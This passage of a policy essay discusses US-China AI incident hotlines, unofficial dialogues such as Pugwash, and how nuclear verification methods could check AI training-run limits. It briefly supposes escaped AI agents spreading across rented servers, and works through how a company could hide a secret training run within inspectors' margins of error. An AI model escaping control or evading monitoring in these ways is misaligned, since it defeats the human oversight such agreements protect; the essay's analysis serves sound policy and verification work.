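The last item would do the most to make the message believable. Suppose Chinese officials think an attack and an accident are equally likely. A simple denial would hardly change their minds, because an attacker would send one too. But an attacker would be reluctant to explain how to defeat its own operation. If 90% of honest messages and 10% of deceptive ones contained instructions that worked, receiving working instructions would lower the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 10%. These percentages are invented. A clever attacker might also sacrifice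 one intruder to protect a second. Beijing would also want to see that the activity stopped when Washington said it would and that American forces made no unusual movements.

The exchange might prevent a war over a misunderstanding, and it would help engineers in both countries find and stop copies of the agent. The second benefit would remain even if neither country had nuclear weapons.

### Where the nuclear model falls short

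Much of the equipment and practice used for nuclear hotlines would also work for AI, including encrypted terminals, trained translators and staff on duty all night. The nuclear risk reduction centers are probably a better model than the direct line between leaders, because most AI incidents will be technical and uncertain, and few will require a president's involvement.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI channels is that a government knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a company's software is doing, so an AI channel depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments. American reviews of new AI models were still voluntary in October 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Legally requiring companies to report escaped agents within an hour would probably help more than improving the hotline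 itself.

An AI agent's actions are also harder to trace than a missile launch. Radar can show roughly where a missile came from, but an agent can run on rented servers in several countries. If it uses an openly released Chinese model, anyone might be running it, and Beijing may not know who. The channel would therefore have to cover systems that neither government controls.

Voice cloning is a good reason to stick with typed messages on dedicated terminals. It also weakens the suggestion in Founders Pledge's investigation that leaders' cell phones had made hotlines less necessary. The investigation pointed out that Trump gave Kim Jong Un his number, but leaders now have less reason to trust an unexpected call on an ordinary phone. Staff could confirm any urgent call by sending a code over a second line.

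Speed is the hardest problem for hotlines. Jiang warns that one country's automated defenses might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This could be over in seconds, before anyone could send a message. A hotline can't stop that exchange, but it could help people decide afterwards whether to retaliate further. Preventing the initial exchange requires a different safeguard, such as a rule that automated defenses may block an intruder but not strike back.

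It is also unclear who would answer a message on the AI channel. The first round of AI talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can pass on a warning about a faulty model, but they can't order an air base to stand down. A message about a power failure at a missile base would have to reach military commanders within minutes, so the AI channel needs a tested connection to the planned military one.

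### Objections

A government can use a hotline to lie. During the 1967 war the Soviet Union used it partly to hide its intentions and gain time, according to the historians Eszter and Agnes Simon. AI makes it more tempting to lie about a cyberattack, because a state could blame a deliberate one on a runaway agent. A government that receives such a message should therefore keep its defenses up while it checks the details. Expecting to need the line again gives the sender some reason to be honest, unless it has already decided on war.

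Hotlines could also encourage risk-taking. A navy might sail closer to a rival's coast if its officers expect a phone call to sort out any accident. This is plausible, and it resembles Beijing's complaint about American patrols. A hotline between two governments seems much less likely to make AI companies test more recklessly. Thomas Schelling, who first proposed a line between Washington and Moscow, also noted that good communications are not always an advantage to someone facing a threat. Leaders might never order a limited attack if they fear they could not explain it to the other side.

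A hotline can go unused because neither side wants to talk. Biddle describes a case from spring 2026, first reported by CNN, in which an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Asking Beijing about the ship might have exposed the mistake, but it would also have warned the crew if the report had been true. An AI incident channel would probably have gone unused too, because the Americans did not know that they were having an AI incident.

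The more familiar problem is that Beijing doesn't answer, and this has partial remedies. Each side could promise to acknowledge every message within ten minutes without commenting on its content, so that duty officers could reply without waiting for instructions. Monthly drills would test whether the other side answers. Officials who know their counterparts, for instance from regular talks, can also keep in touch when their leaders refuse to. None of this would force China to answer in a crisis like the one in 2001, but a missed drill would at least reveal the problem beforehand.

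## Risk-reduction talks between the major powers

Unlike hotlines, which are for emergencies, talks can reduce risk in the years between crises. If American officials kept their missiles on higher alert because they wrongly believed that China had handed launch decisions to software, talks could correct that belief, or at least make them less sure of it. Negotiators can also agree on what their terms mean and prepare text that leaders can adopt when politics allows. Participants also get to know people on the other side whom they can call when something goes wrong.

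In official (Track 1) talks, participants speak for their governments and can commit them, so they are cautious, because other governments may treat a stray remark as an offer. Track 2 talks include no serving officials, only people such as academics, engineers and retired diplomats. In July 2026, for example, the retired State Department official Thomas Countryman went to Beijing for a yearly Track 2 meeting on nuclear security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials attend in a private capacity. People in unofficial talks can't commit anyone, so they can explore ideas freely, but those ideas affect policy only if somebody takes them to a government.

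### Pugwash and missile defense

The best-known Track 2 talks are the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 as meetings of elite scientists from both sides of the Cold War. According to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other before then. The study examines whether the conferences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. It draws heavily on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a history of the scientists' influence on Moscow.

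American scientists had concluded that missile defenses were dangerous. If two rivals each had 1,000 warheads and defenses that could stop 300, a country that suffered a surprise attack might have only 300 warheads left, and the attacker could stop them all. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first in a crisis. In calmer times, the cheapest response to the other side's defenses would be to build 300 more warheads, which would accelerate the arms race.

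Many Soviet scientists found this argument unfamiliar. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have defenses, according to British Pugwash (2025). Rani reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical of the American view in January but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two of the Americans credited those meetings with changing his mind. *Arms control physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that in the 1964 conversations the Americans also proposed a treaty to limit missile defenses, eight years before the two governments signed one.

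The argument could reach the Kremlin in several ways. Some of the Soviet scientists knew senior leaders. At a conference in 1967, a leading scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defense, and their disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a smaller US-Soviet study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

### Other explanations for the treaty

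Rani finds strong evidence that the talks built trust and changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then changed their government's policy. Few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received, and the leaders had other reasons to sign. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and American officials were making the same case against missile defenses in the official negotiations. Soviet leaders may also have decided that the technology didn't work, in which case they gave up very little.

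Rani thinks leaders were about equally likely to have already lost faith in the technology or to still have hopes for it, and that the scientists' arguments were crucial only if they still had hopes. That puts the chance that Pugwash was decisive at around half. One reader pointed out in a comment on the study that this is weaker than Rani's description of the case as a "big win" suggests.

The treaty also did little directly to slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defense against a full-scale attack. The treaty and the accompanying limits on offensive missiles probably helped more by making later negotiations easier.

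British Pugwash also credits a 1962 meeting with helping bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Scientists there developed the idea of sealed boxes of instruments that would detect nuclear tests from ground tremors. But the boxes were most useful for detecting underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, so the link is probably indirect. Evangelista's publisher acknowledges that many observers think such groups had a negligible influence on the end of the Cold War.

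The missile defense case is decent evidence that unofficial talks can spread ideas, but not that they produce new ones, because the Americans arrived with their argument already worked out. Rani attributes the success to participants who met often, trusted each other, had access to leaders, and were pushing a policy those leaders already had reasons to want.

### Who is talking about AI

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) states that the Geneva talks stalled and recommends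 that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to the original Pugwash model. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting between Western and Chinese scientists in the series in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced further statements. The participants are prestigious and have met repeatedly, as the Pugwash scientists did, but no government has adopted their red lines as binding rules.

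The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The participants soon found that they used key terms differently. In August 2024 they published parallel American and Chinese lists of terms as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and they added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that they had still not agreed on a shared glossary. The Chinese experts had begun to explain what they meant by "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American list. The parallel lists still help negotiators see where the two sides mean different things by the same word.

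The dialogue's organizers also identified human control of nuclear launches as common ground before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024, and a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event took pride in this. The dialogue may have helped show that Beijing would accept the wording, but it can't have contributed much to the principle itself, which the United States, Britain and France had already adopted in 2022.

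In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents one American and one Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take regarding acceptable uses of AI in national security. These steps are proposals by individuals, not government commitments. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier joint publication from the dialogue, Xiao urged both countries not to treat their AI competition as an existential struggle and to discuss how to keep AI under human control.

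The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War met from July 14 to 16, 2026, in Castel Gandolfo, a papal retreat near Rome. It brought together Nobel laureates in physics and peace, religious leaders, nuclear policy experts and people from AI companies. One panel included OpenAI's Jason Pruet, the physicist Andre Geim and Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy. The assembly issued the Rome Declaration, which called on governments, AI developers and researchers to act immediately. A public appeal like this can put pressure on governments, but it involves little of the patient persuasion that may have worked at Pugwash.

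### Official talks in late 2026

Official US-China talks on AI took two years to resume. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no discussions had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Later that month, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The first round took place in September, and Stanciuc reports that it did not cover US chip export controls.

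The governments then promised another round of talks for November, according to Xinhua. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, EconoTimes reported. By early December there was no public sign that the November round had happened. When Trump and Xi met that month, Trump said they favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China.

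The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have held occasional consultations since 2010. They met in New York in the week of October 5, 2026. France, which chairs the group, had said in April that it would urge the others to discuss nuclear testing, a halt to producing material for bombs, and measures to reduce strategic risks, a list that did not include AI. None of the five has published any results, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). During the week of the meeting, an American official publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

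The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in November would replace two sets of lapsed talks. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. China stopped nuclear arms control talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. One hopeful change is that Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any arms control (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

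### Whether one forum should cover both subjects

Supporters of combining nuclear and AI talks argue that progress on one could help the other. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that governments' interest in AI safety could help stalled nuclear diplomacy. The Biden-Xi statement on launch decisions is good evidence for this, because China agreed to it while refusing to continue nuclear arms control talks.

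In *Philanthropy and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Thomson and Ingram (2022) propose addressing great power competition itself instead of each danger separately. Both were at the European Leadership Network, which organizes risk-reduction talks, so they have a stake in the proposal. But the Pugwash case supports part of their argument. The Pugwash scientists took years to trust each other, and diplomats who have built similar trust in nuclear talks could use it in talks on AI.

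The main argument against a single forum is that a dispute about one subject would stop work on both. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of talks has an independent 30% chance of breaking down in a given year. The AI talks would have a 70% chance of surviving the year if held separately, but only 49% in a joint forum where either dispute would end both sets of talks. This example exaggerates the benefit of separation, because a crisis over Taiwan could end both sets of talks even if they were separate.

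Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that US-China dialogues last when they have a regular schedule and a narrow subject. One of their models is the two militaries' talks about safety at sea, though China suspended these and other talks in 2022 and later resumed them. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want AI talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls off the agenda.

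AI talks also need company engineers, because governments depend on companies to explain what their models can do and how they test them. Those engineers would have little to contribute to talks about warhead numbers, and officials could not share nuclear secrets in front of them. Perry World House sees an advantage in the companies' role, because their testing standards are already partly public and so are easier to write into an agreement than secret military practices.

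The best arrangement is probably to hold separate official talks on nuclear weapons and AI, with a small group for AI in nuclear command, where the two subjects overlap. CNAS recommends moving that topic to working-level experts. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for agreed channels for senior officials to discuss it. The same outside experts could attend unofficial meetings on both subjects, so they would keep their contacts if one official forum broke down.

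### Whether talks help a rival

Critics have long argued that unofficial talks serve the other side. *The Pugwash Connection*, a Reagan-era article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, called the Pugwash conferences a source of "disarmament propaganda" meant to stop the United States from catching up with Soviet weapons.

The suspicion had some basis. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, chose who could attend, and monitored its delegates, one of whom was a KGB agent. But on missile defense, the Americans mostly influenced the Soviets, whose scientists adopted an American argument. The KGB agent may even have helped by reporting the argument to the Soviet leadership.

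A meeting of experts also seems unlikely to give Beijing much legitimacy when Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The risk of giving away useful information is more serious. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China can presumably learn the same things about the United States. Participants can limit this risk by discussing how to test a model for dangerous behavior without revealing how to train a more capable one, but some safety research also improves capabilities, so the two won't always be easy to separate.

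### Measuring the results

As with hotlines, a good outcome does not prove that the talks helped. There are too few major dialogues for a useful statistical comparison, and nobody can assign them to rival countries at random. Thomson and Ingram suspect that funders see many dialogues as "mere talking shops".

Rani suggests that a few great successes may account for most of the value of dialogues. If one dialogue in 50 helps to produce a major agreement, a funder who supports ten has an 82% chance of seeing no major agreement, even if the whole program is worthwhile. The funder would see much the same result if dialogues never worked. A doctoral researcher responded to Rani's study by pointing out that studying a famous success can't settle which is true. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much good the best talks can do, which leaves open how rare they are.

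Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks and describes its methods as having "strong track records", a stronger claim than the Pugwash evidence justifies. Donors still have to choose which projects to support with limited money. A consortium that Longview helped found received nearly 500 applications for nuclear risk projects in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, less than a tenth of what the promising proposals had requested.

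Organizers could at least test whether their meetings correct false beliefs. Before a meeting, they could ask American participants to predict how the Chinese participants would answer ten questions about AI in missile warning, and ask the Chinese participants to do the reverse. If the predictions were more accurate after the meeting, the participants would have learned something about each other. To find out whether participants passed on what they learned, the organizers would have to ask which officials each of them briefed in the following months, and some participants would not be free to answer.

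## Applying nuclear verification methods to AI agreements

Even if talks between the United States and China produced a limit on AI, neither country would be likely to keep to it for long without a way to verify that the other was doing the same. The United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons despite deeply distrusting each other, and researchers are now trying to adapt those methods to AI.

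*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to make sure nobody diverts material to bombs. In arms control, rival states check each other's weapons against negotiated limits. A US-China agreement on AI would need parts of both, because it would be a bargain between rivals about private industrial sites with many legitimate uses.

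### Checking a missile treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 is a useful example because it combined many verification methods. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They had verified earlier missile limits only with satellites and other intelligence equipment. The INF Treaty added inspections of missile bases and of the sites where each side destroyed its missiles (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

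Verification began with declarations, in which each government told the other how many missiles it had, where they were and how big they were. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that declarations help even if a government lies, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. A false national total is hard to disprove without finding most of the bases. But if a government says that a particular base has 12 missiles, a single visit can prove the claim wrong.

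Each side used satellites to look for undeclared bases, while inspectors visited the declared ones. The inspectors mostly used simple methods, such as counting missiles and measuring them with tape measures. Some treaties also gave missiles serial numbers, which made them harder to swap. The IAEA seals containers of nuclear material so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened them. If the seal is intact and cameras recorded nobody, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again.

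Inspectors also had to make sure that neither country was building new missiles. Each country had about 30 inspectors living next to a missile plant in the other, where they watched the fence and gates without going inside. They checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. American inspectors spent two decades outside one Russian plant while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

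Warheads were harder to check because their design is secret. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but it carried three warheads instead of one. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the missiles apart without seeing how the warheads worked.

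Proving that a single warhead is real takes more care, because a precise measurement could reveal its design. One solution is a device that compares the measurement with a stored reference and shows only a green or red light. Physicists have also designed a method that never records the secret information. Suppose a real warhead would send 600 neutrons into a detector. Its owner secretly loads the detector with 400 counts beforehand, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. The inspector sees 1,000 and learns nothing about the 600. The owner can't adjust the count to suit a fake, because the inspector chooses at random which detector to use on which warhead.

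Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the INF Treaty's. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of cheating and a joint commission failed to settle the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues recommend raising suspicions of cheating early and privately, before either side commits to a public position.

The IAEA's main method is accounting for nuclear material. Governments report how much uranium and plutonium each site has received, used and shipped, and inspectors check whether the remaining stock matches. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. This system once covered only the sites that governments had declared, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to making a bomb at secret ones. The IAEA then negotiated stronger agreements that allow inspectors to visit almost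 any location at short notice and take dust samples. Many countries have accepted these agreements.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every very large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) and let each other monitor it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses an agreement like this to test the comparison with nuclear weapons. The nuclear methods would translate roughly as follows.

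| Nuclear method | Nuclear example | Counterpart for large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Number and location of missiles | Number and location of advanced AI chips |
| Satellites | Searching for undeclared bases | Searching for buildings with unusual power and cooling |
| Inspections | Counting and measuring missiles | Counting chips and testing a random sample |
| Tags and seals | Serial numbers, sealed containers | Chip identity numbers, sealed server cabinets |
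| Monitoring at factory gates | X-rays outside missile plants | Recording every advanced chip that leaves a factory |
| Material accounts | Uranium and plutonium received, used and left over | Computing time available and the work that used it |
| Confirming a warhead | Neutron detectors | Testing a model without revealing its code or weights, the numbers that make it up |

Chips are a natural counterpart to nuclear material in verifying AI agreements because both are hard to make. Getting enough plutonium or enriched uranium is the hardest step in building a bomb, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than mainly searching for secret data centers, since developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. But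 chips are harder to detect than uranium and plutonium because they don't emit telltale radiation or, once removed from a building, leave traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth.

Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost no more than governments already pay for nuclear inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. The comparison excludes the cost of developing new hardware, which could be far higher.

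### Six layers of verification

Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but determining what the chips compute is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared computing work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips also did large amounts of undeclared work, and whether there are large groups of undeclared chips. A cheater will target the check that is easiest to evade, so a verification system is only about as reliable as that check.

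They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually answer all four questions. One layer would use security features inside the AI chips to sign a record of the code and data the chips had used. This would give the clearest view, but the inspecting side would have to trust chips that its rival controls and may have built. Security chips have a poor track record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified one from Intel. Replacing four million AI chips because of a security flaw would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

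Two other layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Analog sensors measure things like electricity use, while trusted computers rerun random pieces of a declared job to check that the results match. Engineers could add some versions of both to existing chips, but inspectors would have to infer the chips' activity from external measurements, so small violations could fall within the margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler tap on the link between a data center and the outside world. It would need far fewer devices but would not capture the traffic between chips inside.

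The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could start soonest because they need little new technology. Projects are hard to keep secret when many people work on them, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Secrecy will become easier if AI does more of the research, because a government that needs only 20 trusted engineers for a secret training run can watch all of them.

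### What physical access can replace

Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology isn't ready, but argue that greater access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could already visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates inspections as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

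Nuclear-style inspections work well for checking where AI chips are, but less well for checking what they do, because an inspector standing next to a server can't see whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Letting the inspector read the code would help, but the code is among the company's most valuable secrets.

One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals partly gets around this problem by having inspectors check wiring instead of code. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the huge amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. This would also block legitimate training, so the proposal suits data centers that are only supposed to run finished models.

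Physical access could therefore make a simple agreement possible several years earlier. Governments would still need better technology if they wanted to allow some large training runs and forbid others in the same building.

### A worked example: 20,000 chips

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, governments must declare any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company has declared a data center with 20,000 chips, each of which can do 400 trillion useful operations per second. An undeclared run that reached the limit would take about 290,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day).

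An American inspector arrives at short notice to check the last 90 days. She compares the building with its floor plan, because a hidden room could hold thousands of extra chips. The IAEA checks nuclear plants this way during and after construction. She then picks 60 chips at random, reads their identity numbers and tests that they work. If the company had moved 1,000 chips elsewhere and left dummies in their place, these tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

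Next she checks the accounts. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days.

| Use of the chips | Company's records, in chip-days | Actual use, in chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Declared training run | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Secret training run | 0 | 300,000 |
| Total | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |

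A company could hide a training run just above the limit even if its records are consistent and every chip is where it should be. A network tap could expose the run, because thousands of chips training one model exchange far more data than chips answering separate customers. Trusted computers could also rerun a random sample of the customers' requests. If work that the company said took 13 hours takes only 10, the company has exaggerated the time to hide other computing.

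A more careful cheater would stay within the margin of error. If these checks can miss 5% of the computing time, the company could hide 90,000 chip-days in this data center, less than a third of what it needs. With four such data centers, it could hide 360,000, which is enough. A whistleblower might be the best chance of catching this, since somebody has to coordinate the secret work at four sites.

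Inspectors would not visit a data center that nobody had declared, but chip factories' records could reveal that one exists. If a country has received a million chips and inspectors can account for only 980,000, the missing 20,000 could fill an undeclared data center. This method works only if the records cover Chinese factories as well as foreign ones. Chips sold before the agreement would be a serious gap, so governments would have to find as many of them as possible and rely on intelligence agencies for the rest.

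### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it being cut up, but anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them in minutes. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The IAEA times its inspections to catch a diversion of nuclear material before anyone could finish a bomb, which usually means a visit every one, three or twelve months. Large training runs can also last for months, which leaves time to catch one, but probably only with continuous monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart also suggest security measures to keep weights from leaving a data center. These would protect a model from thieves, but wouldn't reliably stop a government from taking the weights itself.

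Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If they needed only a third as much, the secret run in the example would take about 97,000 chip-days, and a single data center could almost hide it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is much more stable. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, though critics say its thresholds are several times too high.

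Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computation can work forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models, so that governments can understand new abilities and use them for defense before they spread. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring a larger number of ordinary businesses under inspection. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers questions, without a new training run.

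A third difficulty is that civilian and military uses look alike. A missile silo has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places data centers in between. They are large and visible, but one data center might run a shopping assistant and analyze spy photographs on the same day. Civilian nuclear technology has the same problem, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid some of this problem, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for.

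Inspectors could still learn other secrets, such as how quickly a country can mobilize its computers for war. Daley worries that a government that fears spying will give inspectors less data, which will raise doubts about whether it is cheating and lead its rival to demand more access, making the fear worse. He proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building.

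According to Lawfare, an early test by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organizations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data without revealing that data to each other. The method resembles a neutron detector that confirms a warhead without exposing its design. But these partners wanted the test to work, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the hardware currently used for such private computation.

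The most basic difference between nuclear and AI verification may be that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. AI has no comparable test that reliably reveals harmful behavior in advance. The INF Treaty banned missiles by their range, without measuring how dangerous each one was. But a missile's range is a better indicator of the threat it poses than the size of a training run is for a model. Governments may therefore have to choose between a rule they can check fairly well and one that targets the danger more closely.

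Because of these differences, an AI agreement can't simply copy a nuclear treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that the comparison can still be useful. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also valuable.

### How much certainty is enough

Better instruments would not settle every argument about verification. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

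Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Panda also considers politics the main historical obstacle to verification. Research is still worth doing before governments want an agreement, because it takes time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

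Export controls could provide a modest trial of AI verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, among other things, live video tours in which an auditor tells staff at a foreign data center where to point the camera, to check that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so starting small makes sense. But buyers accept such checks to get chips, and the Chinese government would not have that reason to open a data center full of Chinese-made chips.

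### What nuclear experts can bring to AI

The practical routines of nuclear inspection would transfer best to data centers. Inspectors know how to choose items at random, work with escorts who watch them for signs of spying, and make sure nobody has tampered with their equipment.

Experience drafting nuclear treaties would also help lawyers write an AI agreement, although they could not reuse much of the text. The inspection rules for START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, ran to 74 pages, and an AI agreement would need just as much detail. For example, if a company trains a model, stops for a month and then continues with new data, lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as one training run or two. Otherwise a developer could divide a large run into several small ones to avoid the rules for large runs.

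Nuclear laboratories could contribute their experience in building instruments that both sides of a rivalry trust. In the Joint Verification Experiments, American and Soviet scientists tested their methods at each other's nuclear test sites. AI researchers would have to supply most of the knowledge about chips and models, which is one reason Panda proposes an exchange between experts in the two fields.

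Demand for this work is growing. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by a supporter of verification technology. Some arms control specialists are already interested. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day event at which about 60 professionals, young researchers and students looked for lessons for AI in arms control data.

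This could draw away people nuclear arms control will need later. Mayhew and colleagues warn that, with progress stalled, future negotiators may lack the necessary skills. Their training workshop had 25 participants. A former missile inspector who spends five years on data centers will stay good at negotiating, but may fall behind on missiles and lose contact with the people who run them.

For now, though, a shortage of arms control work is probably a bigger threat to these skills than recruitment into AI. The IAEA still needs inspectors, but the United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's weapons under a treaty, and funders turn down many promising nuclear projects. AI money could keep some specialists in verification who would otherwise leave. There is little direct evidence either way, and attending a two-day event doesn't show that someone has changed careers. Funders could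 reduce the risk by paying for joint posts that keep people in nuclear arms control part-time, and by training new people as well as hiring experienced ones.

### Using AI to monitor nuclear arsenals

AI expertise can also help reduce nuclear risks. A meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) discussed this as well as nuclear lessons for AI. Monitoring arsenals is an obvious use for AI now that New START inspections have ended. According to FAS, those inspections let officials count the missiles and bombers at a base and check how many warheads one of them carried.

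*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) proposes replacing on-site inspectors with satellites and other remote sensors, used with the observed country's cooperation. According to FAS's summary, this could quickly reveal changes in nuclear posture or a large build-up above agreed limits. It may also be easier to negotiate, because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. There is some precedent for such cooperation, since earlier treaties sometimes required countries to open roofs so that satellites could see the weapons underneath.

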